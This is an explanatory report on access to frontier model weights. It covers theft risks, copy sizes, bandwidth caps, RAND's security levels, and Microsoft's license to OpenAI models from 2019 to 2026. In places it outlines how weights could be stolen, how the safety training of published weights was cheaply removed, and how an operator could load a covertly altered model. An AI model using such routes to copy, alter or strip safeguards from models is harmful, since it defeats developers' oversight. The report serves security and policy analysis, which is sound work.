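# Who Else Holds Frontier AI Models: Investors' and Cloud Partners' Rights to Model Weights and Copies of Them

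## Model weights and the three ways a partner can have access to them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. The company that trains the model, its developer, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and software adjusts the numbers a little after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who has those files, along with the code and machines to run them, can use the model without the developer.

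OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but sell access to the models over the internet. Developers also raise money from investors who may want a license to the technology in return, rent machines from cloud companies and data-center owners, and let the largest cloud companies offer the models to their own customers. Each of these arrangements gives an outside organization some form of access to the weights, which may be a contractual right, physical possession of the servers that store them, or an administrator's login. The risks depend on the form of access.

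### Why the weights are worth stealing

In a 2024 report that drew on interviews with 32 experts, the American research organization RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. They are the product of all the expensive parts of development, namely the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival that wanted the same model would have to pay for all of this again unless it had the weight files. With the files, it would need only the model's architecture (the plan of layers and connections that determines how the weights fit together) and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and thought that a thief might infer the architecture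 from the structure of the weights.

Model weights are a single digital object, which makes them easier to secure than a developer's know-how but also easier to steal in full. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that techniques and design knowledge are spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them.

A developer also can't supervise a copy of the model that someone else holds. On its own service, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and replace a faulty version, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 is now old and small, and removing a frontier model's safety training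 would probably cost more, but the cost would still be trivial compared with that of training the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND knew by 2024 of at least one leading model, perhaps two, that had leaked and could not be recovered, and it cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence of safety, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

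### What a holder needs besides the weights

Three more things turn the files into a working model. A tokenizer cuts text into the numbered tokens the model takes as input, and turns the model's output back into text. It is a small file, but with the wrong one the model produces gibberish. Inference code carries out the calculations in the order the architecture prescribes. Accelerators, the specialized chips that AI runs on, do the arithmetic at a useful speed.

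Kimi K3, a model of near-frontier size that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published for anyone to download, shows how much hardware it takes to run such a model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). One outside user ran it on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, according to that user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. The inference program SGLang worked, but another, vLLM, hit a memory bug while loading the weights. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) describes running the model on a single Apple computer with 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which read the rest of the weights from storage as it needed them. The computer took 4.14 seconds per token at first and 1.87 seconds after the researchers reworked the software. At the faster rate, a 500-word answer takes about 20 minutes. Hardware therefore limits how fast a holder can run a model and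 how many people it can serve, more than whether the model runs at all.

For a closed model, the code may be the larger obstacle. Moonshot's users could use public software and instructions. A thief with closed weights would have to steal or reconstruct the matching code, whereas a licensee can ask for it and a cloud company that already runs the model has a working version installed. These differences affect whether a partner has a usable copy, meaning one it could run without the developer's help.

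### The size of a copy

A model's storage size is its number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it transfers the whole model in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the size and transfer time both double.

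Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*, and its files total about 1,560 GB, according to *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026). That is slightly more than half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores many of the numbers in a compressed four-bit format. The same 10-gigabit link would move the files in 21 minutes. Connections inside a modern rack of AI servers are far faster. *FlashBoot* (2026) measured about 826 GB a second for large transfers between machines in one rack, which would move 1 TB in just over a second.

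Ordinary use of a model produces almost no traffic by comparison, since only text goes in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that one group of chips serving Llama 3.1 405B, another Meta model, needs 85 kilobytes a second. At that rate, 1 TB would take 136 days to leave. This difference is the basis for the idea of capping the outgoing bandwidth of any system that holds weights, so that it can answer questions but cannot send out the model.

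RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Caps are weaker at large sites because a site with a thousand such groups needs a thousand times the allowance. Anyone who could pool that allowance could copy out the terabyte in a little over three hours. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from walking out with the drives.

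### Why copies multiply, and why developers share them

A replica is one full set of weights loaded on a group of accelerators. Each replica can answer only a limited number of requests at once, so a popular service has to run many. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* examines a layout for Kimi K3 in which each replica takes 32 accelerators. At that size, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would hold more than 3,000 complete copies of the weights.

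Those copies are in many buildings, because developers take capacity where they can get it and want machines near their users. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts this with training, when the weights change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model goes into service, finished copies spread to rented accelerators in third-party data centers and remain in memory as long as the service runs. Far fewer organizations are involved than there are replicas, but every additional site has its own staff, doors and network. RAND includes less secure extra copies among its 38 routes to theft, and treats keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

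Developers accept this exposure for commercial reasons. Training costs more than most of them can pay out of revenue, and an investor that puts in billions can ask for rights to the technology. A developer without enough data centers of its own also has to put its weights on someone else's machines. The largest fleets of chips belong to the hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud computing at the greatest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Selling through these clouds makes it easier to reach their existing customers. A bank that already keeps its data with one cloud, and has approved that cloud's security and billing, will find it easier to buy a model there than to sign up with a new supplier. The bank would be buying a managed model service, in which customers call the model through the cloud and never receive the weights.

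### Legal right, physical custody and operational access

A partner can have access to model weights in three ways. A legal right is contractual permission to use, copy or modify the weights, whether or not the partner has a copy. Physical custody is possession of the hardware that stores a copy. Operational access is the ability to run, read, copy or change the weights through accounts, keys and software.

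A partner can have any one of these kinds of access without the other two, as a hypothetical case shows. Larkfield has developed one valuable model. Harrow, an investor, has a license to use and modify the model but has never received the files. Stonegate rents out servers in a data center it owns. Its disks hold Larkfield's encrypted weights, but it has no keys to decrypt them. Tidewater rents servers from Stonegate and sells the model to its own cloud customers. Its engineers hold the accounts that load the weights and start and stop the model. Its contract allows it to run the model for those customers but gives it no license to use the weights for its own purposes.

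| Partner | Legal right | Physical custody | Operational access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow, investor | Yes, a license to use and modify | No | No |
| Stonegate, landlord | No | Yes, owns the servers | No, lacks the keys |
| Tidewater, cloud service | Only to serve customers | No, rents the servers | Yes, runs the model |

The danger with Harrow is that it might lawfully use the model in ways Larkfield doesn't want. It might turn the model into a competing product or train away its safeguards, and if the license permits this, Larkfield cannot sue for breach. Until delivery, Harrow has only a claim on Larkfield, so the date when the contract entitles it to the files matters a great deal. Harrow's right to use the model ends when the license expires or a termination clause takes effect, but if it has the files by then, it could keep using them unlawfully. Investors can also press for more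 than their contracts give them. RAND describes "organizational leverage attacks", in which funding that looked innocent at first is later used to force a company to grant access, and it recommends vetting investors when the likely attackers include states.

Stonegate's weak point is theft by its own staff or by intruders. RAND cites a Chicago data center where robbers incapacitated the guard and took servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. Encrypted disks would have been of little use to them without the keys. A running model is more exposed because the chips need the weights in readable form to compute. Jain and colleagues describe how someone with physical access could tap the memory or the connections between chips. One countermeasure is confidential computing, which uses hardware features meant to keep data unreadable to the machine's owner during use. Experts consulted for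 *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance among AI security measures. Custody ends when Larkfield removes the hardware or wipes it. Wiping is easy to neglect, and RAND lists discarded storage devices as a common source of leaks.

Tidewater's engineers could copy the weights or alter them. Permissions are the main barrier between an engineer and the files. For example, under Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), engineers on the company's own frontier models must belong to designated permission groups and log in with hardware security tokens, and the company encrypts stored model data under keys from a central key service. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes that researchers work through hardened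 software interfaces, to limit how many people can reach the weights on their own authority. Some of RAND's experts would cut the number of authorized people to the low tens, but others called this unnecessary or unworkable. A partner that operates the model adds its own people to that number, and the developer does not choose them.

Alteration gets less attention than copying, and RAND's report excludes it. It may be harder to notice, since no file goes missing. An operator could load a modified version that behaves normally except with certain customers or on certain subjects. Larkfield can end Tidewater's access within minutes by revoking its keys if Larkfield controls them, but it needs Tidewater's cooperation if the keys are in Tidewater's own key service. Even prompt revocation only prevents future reads, so any copy someone has already made would still exist, as it would after a license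 ended or a server was removed.

Partners rarely fit only one row of the table. A hyperscaler usually owns the machines on which it runs a model, so it has both custody and operational access. It may also be an investor with a license.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades the protection of weights by the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. SL3 extends this to criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee, SL4 to the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 to most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from an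 industry task force, aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its design keeps the weights in enclaves that each occupy a single building, on a network with no outside connection. The design covers training and a developer's internal use. RAND had already noted that serving customers at SL5 would need further research. The scale applies to every place that holds the weights, so if a developer reaches SL4 in its own buildings but places a copy with a partner at SL2, the model is protected against theft only at SL2.

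## Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology from 2019 to 2025

Microsoft had all three kinds of access to OpenAI's models at once, whereas the hypothetical case above divides them among Harrow, Stonegate and Tidewater. It invested about $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and received a license to the technology in return. It owned the data centers where OpenAI trained its models, and from 2021 it sold those models to its own cloud customers.

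Much of the public evidence about the license comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, argued that they had abandoned a charitable mission for profit. Internal emails, text messages, sworn testimony and the original 2019 contract became public before and during a trial in April and May 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not depend on what Microsoft's license allowed. The evidence varies in quality. A private message from 2020 is a better guide to what OpenAI handed over than an executive's testimony six years later, and some terms of the 2023 agreement are known only from press reports.

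### The 2019 investment

OpenAI became a Microsoft cloud customer in 2016, but at first Microsoft got little from the arrangement besides publicity. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (GPUs are the most common type of accelerator). His view later changed, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. In June 2019 he wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" on seeing how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. The email first became public in the US antitrust case against Google. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models more promising.

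In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for a second billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercializing them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for the very capable system it was founded to build. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse any license that conflicted with its mission.

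GeekWire, drawing on the filings, says the same deal included a commercial license to OpenAI's technology but doesn't mention a model-by-model choice. The two accounts may be compatible if the contract granted a license in principle and left OpenAI some discretion over what it covered. By late 2023, though, Nadella was describing Microsoft's rights in terms that suggested OpenAI had little such discretion.

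The investment also gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed the investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of votes, weighted by how much money each investor had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could block any of these decisions alone. This gave Microsoft leverage whenever OpenAI wanted to reorganize, but no formal say over when OpenAI released a model.

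As OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, Microsoft built a supercomputer specifically for OpenAI's training work, and Cai (2020) reported that it ranked fifth in the world. Any model that OpenAI trained there was on Microsoft's hardware from the start, whether or not Microsoft had a license to it.

### Microsoft's copy of GPT-3

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it was the world's largest language model, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI first sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. On September 22, 2020, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would also have an exclusive license to GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) described it as a license for Microsoft's "own products and services".

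Microsoft's exclusivity applied to the GPT-3 model itself, and OpenAI went on selling access to the model through its API. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) reported that only Microsoft would get the underlying code, which would let it embed the model in its products. Cai relays a similar confirmation that a Microsoft spokesperson gave to The Verge. Both reports refer to code rather than weights, but "code" was probably shorthand for both, since GPT-3's abilities came from its training and code alone would have been of little use to Microsoft.

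A text message from Altman is much more direct. In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman wrote to him the next month, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" (exhibit 105 in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). Altman was writing privately, within weeks of the deal, to a critic he wanted to placate, so he had reason to play down what Microsoft had received. The message is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI delivered the model and didn't merely promise it. It is less informative about whether the copy came with training code or whether Microsoft would also get later versions.

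Delivering GPT-3's weights to Microsoft would have been easy. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 350 GB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in under five minutes. If the files were already in Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI may only have had to copy them from one account to another.

Altman added that OpenAI could still release its work and would keep giving everyone API access. Musk later testified that Altman had assured him the product would remain open and available to all, according to Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake'* (2026). But OpenAI could cut off API access at any time, so it is much weaker than having a copy, as Microsoft did.

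### Microsoft runs the models itself

The companies closed a second investment deal, for up to $2 billion, in March 2021. Altman had told Microsoft's negotiators in February that OpenAI wanted to make them commercially successful and would move "significantly" from the term sheet. The companies did not disclose the deal until January 2023, so outsiders trying to work out Microsoft's rights did not know about it for almost two years.

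Meanwhile, Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its products. In 2021 it used GPT-3 in Power Apps, a tool for making business software without programming. Its subsidiary GitHub worked with OpenAI on Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3. That November Microsoft announced the Azure OpenAI Service, named after its cloud, Azure. In *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, Microsoft promised customers GPT-3 with the security and compliance they expected from Azure.

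Microsoft ran this managed model service itself, separately from OpenAI's own API, so a bank, for example, could build a product on GPT-3 with Microsoft as its only supplier. To run the service, Microsoft needed usable copies of the models on its machines and engineers with permission to load and restart them. It also needed new files each time OpenAI released a model that Azure was going to sell. The service is therefore better evidence of continuing deliveries than the license announcement, but only for the models Microsoft offered.

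By 2022, Nadella was worried about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. In an email that April, as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion more, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the operating system of its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. According to GeekWire's report from the courtroom, Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and was therefore "outsourcing" much of its core development. He wanted Microsoft to have access to the resulting intellectual property (IP) and its own people to keep learning.

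The $10 billion investment followed in January 2023. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) gives Nadella's account of what Microsoft had obtained over the three deals. Microsoft had an exclusive license to develop commercial products from OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the right to do the same. Microsoft also had OpenAI's "know-how" and could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, a number due to rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees.

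Those placements gave Microsoft's engineers a chance to learn from OpenAI's staff which training methods had worked and which had failed. They could not get that knowledge from copies of the weights, and they could use it on a model of their own.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft made GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, available to the public before OpenAI did. A Microsoft speaker later said that the company "took the large model" in February 2023 and put it into its search engine, Bing. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March.

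Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release, but Kokotajlo said Microsoft went ahead without its approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

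Microsoft had no obvious reason to make that admission unless it was true, so the central facts are fairly certain. They come from press interviews and a company statement rather than a contract or court exhibit, and they do not establish that Microsoft broke its license or show exactly how Bing's engineers accessed the model. Microsoft most likely ran its own copy, as it did for Azure.

If so, the test shows how a developer's control weakens once a licensee can operate the model. OpenAI can hold back a model on its own service by not switching it on, but the joint board could review Microsoft's plans only if Microsoft submitted them, and it had no technical means of stopping a test it didn't know about. The test also shows that Microsoft had use of at least one OpenAI model well before its public release. Such early access is normal when two companies are preparing a joint launch, but it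 means a partner can run a model before the developer has decided whether it is safe.

### What Microsoft could have done without OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board. Mira Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott to tell them of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Brockman and several researchers resigned the same day, and hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft. Microsoft drew up papers for a new subsidiary to employ them and estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days.

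While the outcome was still uncertain, Nadella told On With Kara Swisher (*Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman*, 2023), "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He said that Microsoft's customers would have nothing to worry about if OpenAI disappeared the next day. He added that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to continue the development work by itself, as well as to serve the existing products.

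The statement mixes a legal claim with a practical one and does not mention weights, though Microsoft's rights probably did cover them. When OpenAI summarized the revised agreement of October 2025, it listed model weights and inference code among the items to which Microsoft "retains" rights, which implies that Microsoft already had those rights. How much Microsoft possessed in November 2023 depended on the model.

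Microsoft had usable copies of the models it was selling through Azure. Its own engineers ran those services on its own machines, and the services would have kept running if every OpenAI employee had resigned. It is less clear whether Microsoft could have used the models OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI trained on Microsoft's servers, so the files would have been there, but in accounts that OpenAI controlled. Microsoft would have had physical custody of the files and perhaps a legal claim to them. To get a working model from them, it might have needed OpenAI's keys, its unreleased code, or help from the employees who had just resigned.

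Nadella also said that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He was describing technical work, such as building infrastructure and optimizing kernels, the small programs that tell an accelerator how to carry out each calculation. Engineers who do this for a particular model usually need to know its architecture and to run it, so the remark is modest evidence that Microsoft had operational access beyond the finished products, though not that it could read everything OpenAI had.

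At the trial, Nadella said he had been trying to assure customers that they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. He may well have overstated Microsoft's independence to calm them. His claim about existing products is still believable, because Azure was already serving them. His claim that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's research alone is more doubtful, and the company's plan to spend $25 billion on hiring the team suggests that it did not want to try. Microsoft also wanted to keep those people from joining a competitor, and Nadella said in his deposition that this would have been the worst outcome. Even so, Microsoft needed researchers to build a successor to GPT-4, because the model's weights would have kept its products going only until rivals released something better.

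Nadella also testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's IP but not control over the company, according to *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026). Consistent with that, Microsoft could not prevent Altman's dismissal, but it had considerable influence over what followed. In text messages about a new OpenAI board, Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon as candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that Altman and others had asked for his views and that OpenAI's board could have ignored them. The UK competition authority later examined the extent of this kind of influence.

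### The AGI clause

Unusually, Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI. The 2019 contract, which became a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording is almost identical to that in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to GeekWire, that decision belonged to OpenAI's board. The board that dismissed Altman with a few minutes' notice to Microsoft could therefore also end Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's future work. Nolan adds that Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would prematurely declare some impressive model to be AGI.

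Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, says Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". According to GeekWire, Microsoft would have lost only access to future models. Nadella's testimony fits GeekWire's account, since according to Piedmont Exedra the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in technology that came after AGI.

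The difference would have mattered to customers. On the broad reading, Microsoft would have had to stop selling GPT-4 as soon as OpenAI declared that some later system was AGI. On the narrow reading, Microsoft could have kept using every model it already had and would have been excluded only from the new system and its successors. OpenAI's 2019 announcement favors the narrow reading, because a model completed before AGI would still be "pre-AGI" technology afterwards.

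On either reading, the clause affected only Microsoft's legal right. While OpenAI trained exclusively on Azure, its first AGI would have been on Microsoft's hardware when Microsoft had no right to use it. To prevent that use, OpenAI would have depended on encryption, its control of the accounts and Microsoft's willingness to honor the contract. Microsoft would have found the clause much harder to evade if OpenAI had trained the system in its own buildings.

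The 2019 definition was also difficult to apply because it didn't list the work that counted or include a test of whether a system outperformed humans at it. The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial standard, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison quotes this from a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, which relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

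The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's corporate structure. From 2019, its for-profit arm capped how much each investor could earn, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, remarked at the time that the cap was too high to be much of a constraint. Under the reported 2023 standard, Microsoft would lose its claim on new technology only once OpenAI could afford to pay its early investors in full. That standard makes some commercial sense, but it has little to do with whether a machine can do most human work. A system that could do most human work might earn modest profits because competitors had similar systems, while a less capable one might earn $100 billion if enough people subscribed to it.

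The financial standard made an early declaration much less plausible. OpenAI's revenue, before costs, was $2 billion in 2023 and a little over $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI still had some room to argue, because the reported test was whether a system had the ability to generate the profits, and it could have tried to show that with a forecast.

OpenAI and Microsoft never had to resolve such an argument. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, and investors had made a large part of their funding conditional on the change. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent. The agreement they reached that October extended Microsoft's license to models built after AGI.

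## How Microsoft's rights changed in October 2025 and April 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on October 28, 2025, and amended it on April 27, 2026. The October agreement extended most of Microsoft's rights and protected them against an early declaration of AGI. The April amendment made Microsoft's license non-exclusive, so OpenAI could grant similar rights to other companies. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models now runs through 2032.

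Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from two short joint announcements. Microsoft (2025) attached a copy of the October announcement as an exhibit when it reported the deal to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Readers therefore have to infer the contract's terms from the wording of the announcements, and a few phrases are ambiguous.

### The October 2025 terms

As part of the deal, Microsoft supported the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5%. Nolan notes that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls the company.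 Owning shares in a company does not entitle anyone to copy its models, so Microsoft's right to the weights depends on the license.

The license covers OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It now includes models built after AGI, which earlier agreements excluded, but only "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say what these guardrails are or who decides whether they are appropriate. The guardrails could be technical limits that OpenAI builds into the systems it delivers, or promises about how Microsoft will test and use a model. Promises would protect OpenAI only if Microsoft kept them, and in 2022 Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in Bing before the joint safety board had reviewed it.

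OpenAI also gave up its power to decide alone when it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The panel apparently could not declare AGI itself, because the companies described it only as verifying OpenAI's declaration. They did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them or publish the test they would apply. According to a transcript from Microsoft (2025), Nadella said on an earnings call the next day that he didn't expect AGI "as defined, at least, by us in our contract" anytime soon. The contract therefore still contained a definition, but he did not say whether it was the 2019 wording, the reported $100 billion profit standard or something new.

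Under the October terms, a verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its rights to OpenAI's research and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would have kept its license to the models, so Azure customers no longer had to worry that a declaration would take away models they already used.

The joint announcement gave AGI as the only end point for Microsoft's exclusive rights. But Microsoft told investors on the earnings call that these rights would last "until AGI or through 2030". Its exclusivity was therefore due to end at least two years before its license did, even if OpenAI never declared AGI.

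Part of that exclusivity covered the API. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies, but if customers used such a product through an API, OpenAI could offer it only on Azure. Other products could run on any cloud, and OpenAI could sell API access to US national security customers wherever they kept their data. These rules limited where OpenAI could sell its models more than where it could store them. For example, OpenAI could load the same weights on another company's servers to run a chatbot without breaking Azure's exclusivity.

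Microsoft also lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, although OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that Microsoft had exchanged a cloud exclusivity it was struggling to deliver for long-term access to the technology. The change also affects Microsoft's access to copies of the models. If OpenAI trains a model in another company's data center instead of on Azure, Microsoft has no copy until OpenAI delivers one, even if its license permits it to have one.

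Microsoft's rights exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware. The exclusion matters little for the models Microsoft sells to businesses, but the companies didn't explain how it applies to a model that OpenAI designs specifically for a device. They also agreed that OpenAI could publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria". The criteria probably limit how capable those models can be, since Microsoft's exclusive license would have been worth much less if OpenAI had published the weights of its best models.

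Finally, the agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI listed this as a new provision, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted it. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, the resulting models are subject to "compute thresholds". The companies published no figure but described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

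The threshold is presumably a cap on the computing power Microsoft may use to train such a model, though it could also be a level above which extra conditions apply. Either way, Microsoft could train a model larger than any on the market in October 2025 without reaching it. A fixed cap would become more restrictive over time, because a training run that was exceptional in 2025 may be ordinary a few years later. Models that Microsoft trains without OpenAI's IP face no such limit. The clause is also good evidence that the license lets Microsoft build new models with OpenAI's technology, since it would otherwise be pointless.

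### Research IP and the weights of released models

OpenAI divided its IP into two classes, and Microsoft's rights to each expire at different times. It defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". These might include ways of selecting training data or keeping a long training run from failing. Microsoft's rights to research IP last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.

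The announcement defines research IP to include, for example, "models intended for internal deployment or research only". It continues, "Beyond that, research IP does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code", and also excludes fine-tuning code and any IP related to data center hardware and software.

The sentence ends with the statement that "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights", so the exclusion works in Microsoft's favor. The exclusion keeps the weights of released models out of the class that expires by 2030. OpenAI gave no separate date for the items on the list, but a model consists of its architecture and weights, so a license to models through 2032 should cover them for the same period. Nolan also concludes that Microsoft keeps these rights for OpenAI's production models until 2032.

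Microsoft's business at the time fits this interpretation. The day after the announcement, Microsoft told investors that its engineers had increased the output per GPU of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by more than 30% during the previous quarter. The engineers could hardly have done this without running both models themselves, and Microsoft gave no sign that it would soon stop running them.

The list also includes fine-tuning code, which suggests that Microsoft may modify OpenAI's models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular kind of work. A company that only wanted to run the models as delivered would not need this code.

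### The dispute over unreleased models

Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI keeps for its own use are less clear and depend mainly on what the words "Beyond that" mean.

The words "beyond that" most naturally mean "apart from those internal models". If a shop said that its sale includes display items and, beyond that, does not include furniture, a customer would expect a discount on the sofa in the window but not on one from the warehouse. On this reading, an internal model's weights would be research IP because the whole model is, but the weights of every other model would not be. Microsoft would then have rights to internal models, including their weights, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030.

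Nolan, reporting for Fortune on the day of the announcement, interprets the agreement more narrowly. She writes that Microsoft will not have the weights or core architectural details of any model considered "research". On this view, Microsoft can learn how OpenAI built an internal model but has no right to the model itself. Nolan doesn't attribute this claim to anyone at either company, so it may be her own interpretation of the same sentences.

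The definition gives her reading some support, because weights are the product of a method and it is odd to classify them as "confidential methods". OpenAI also had an obvious reason to want this result, since an unreleased model may be its most valuable asset and the company may have held it back on purpose.

The final clause of the sentence is a problem for Nolan's reading, however. If research IP never includes weights, then the weights of internal models are non-research IP, to which Microsoft "retains" its rights. Taken literally, this would give Microsoft access to the internal models for longer, possibly through 2032. Nolan's reading works only if the final clause applies to released models alone, which the companies did not say. His reading also leaves little reason to list internal models as research IP, because a model without its weights and architecture is not much more than a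 description. The broader reading, with access until 2030 at the latest, fits the text better. The contract could still support Nolan's reading, since a summary this short may have left out a definition or an exception.

Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI trains a model to help its own researchers and doesn't release it. On the broader reading, Microsoft could use the model until the end of 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that happened sooner. On Nolan's reading, Microsoft could not use it while it stayed internal. After 2030, Microsoft could not use the internal model on either reading. If OpenAI released it in 2031, the license to models and products should cover it from then on.

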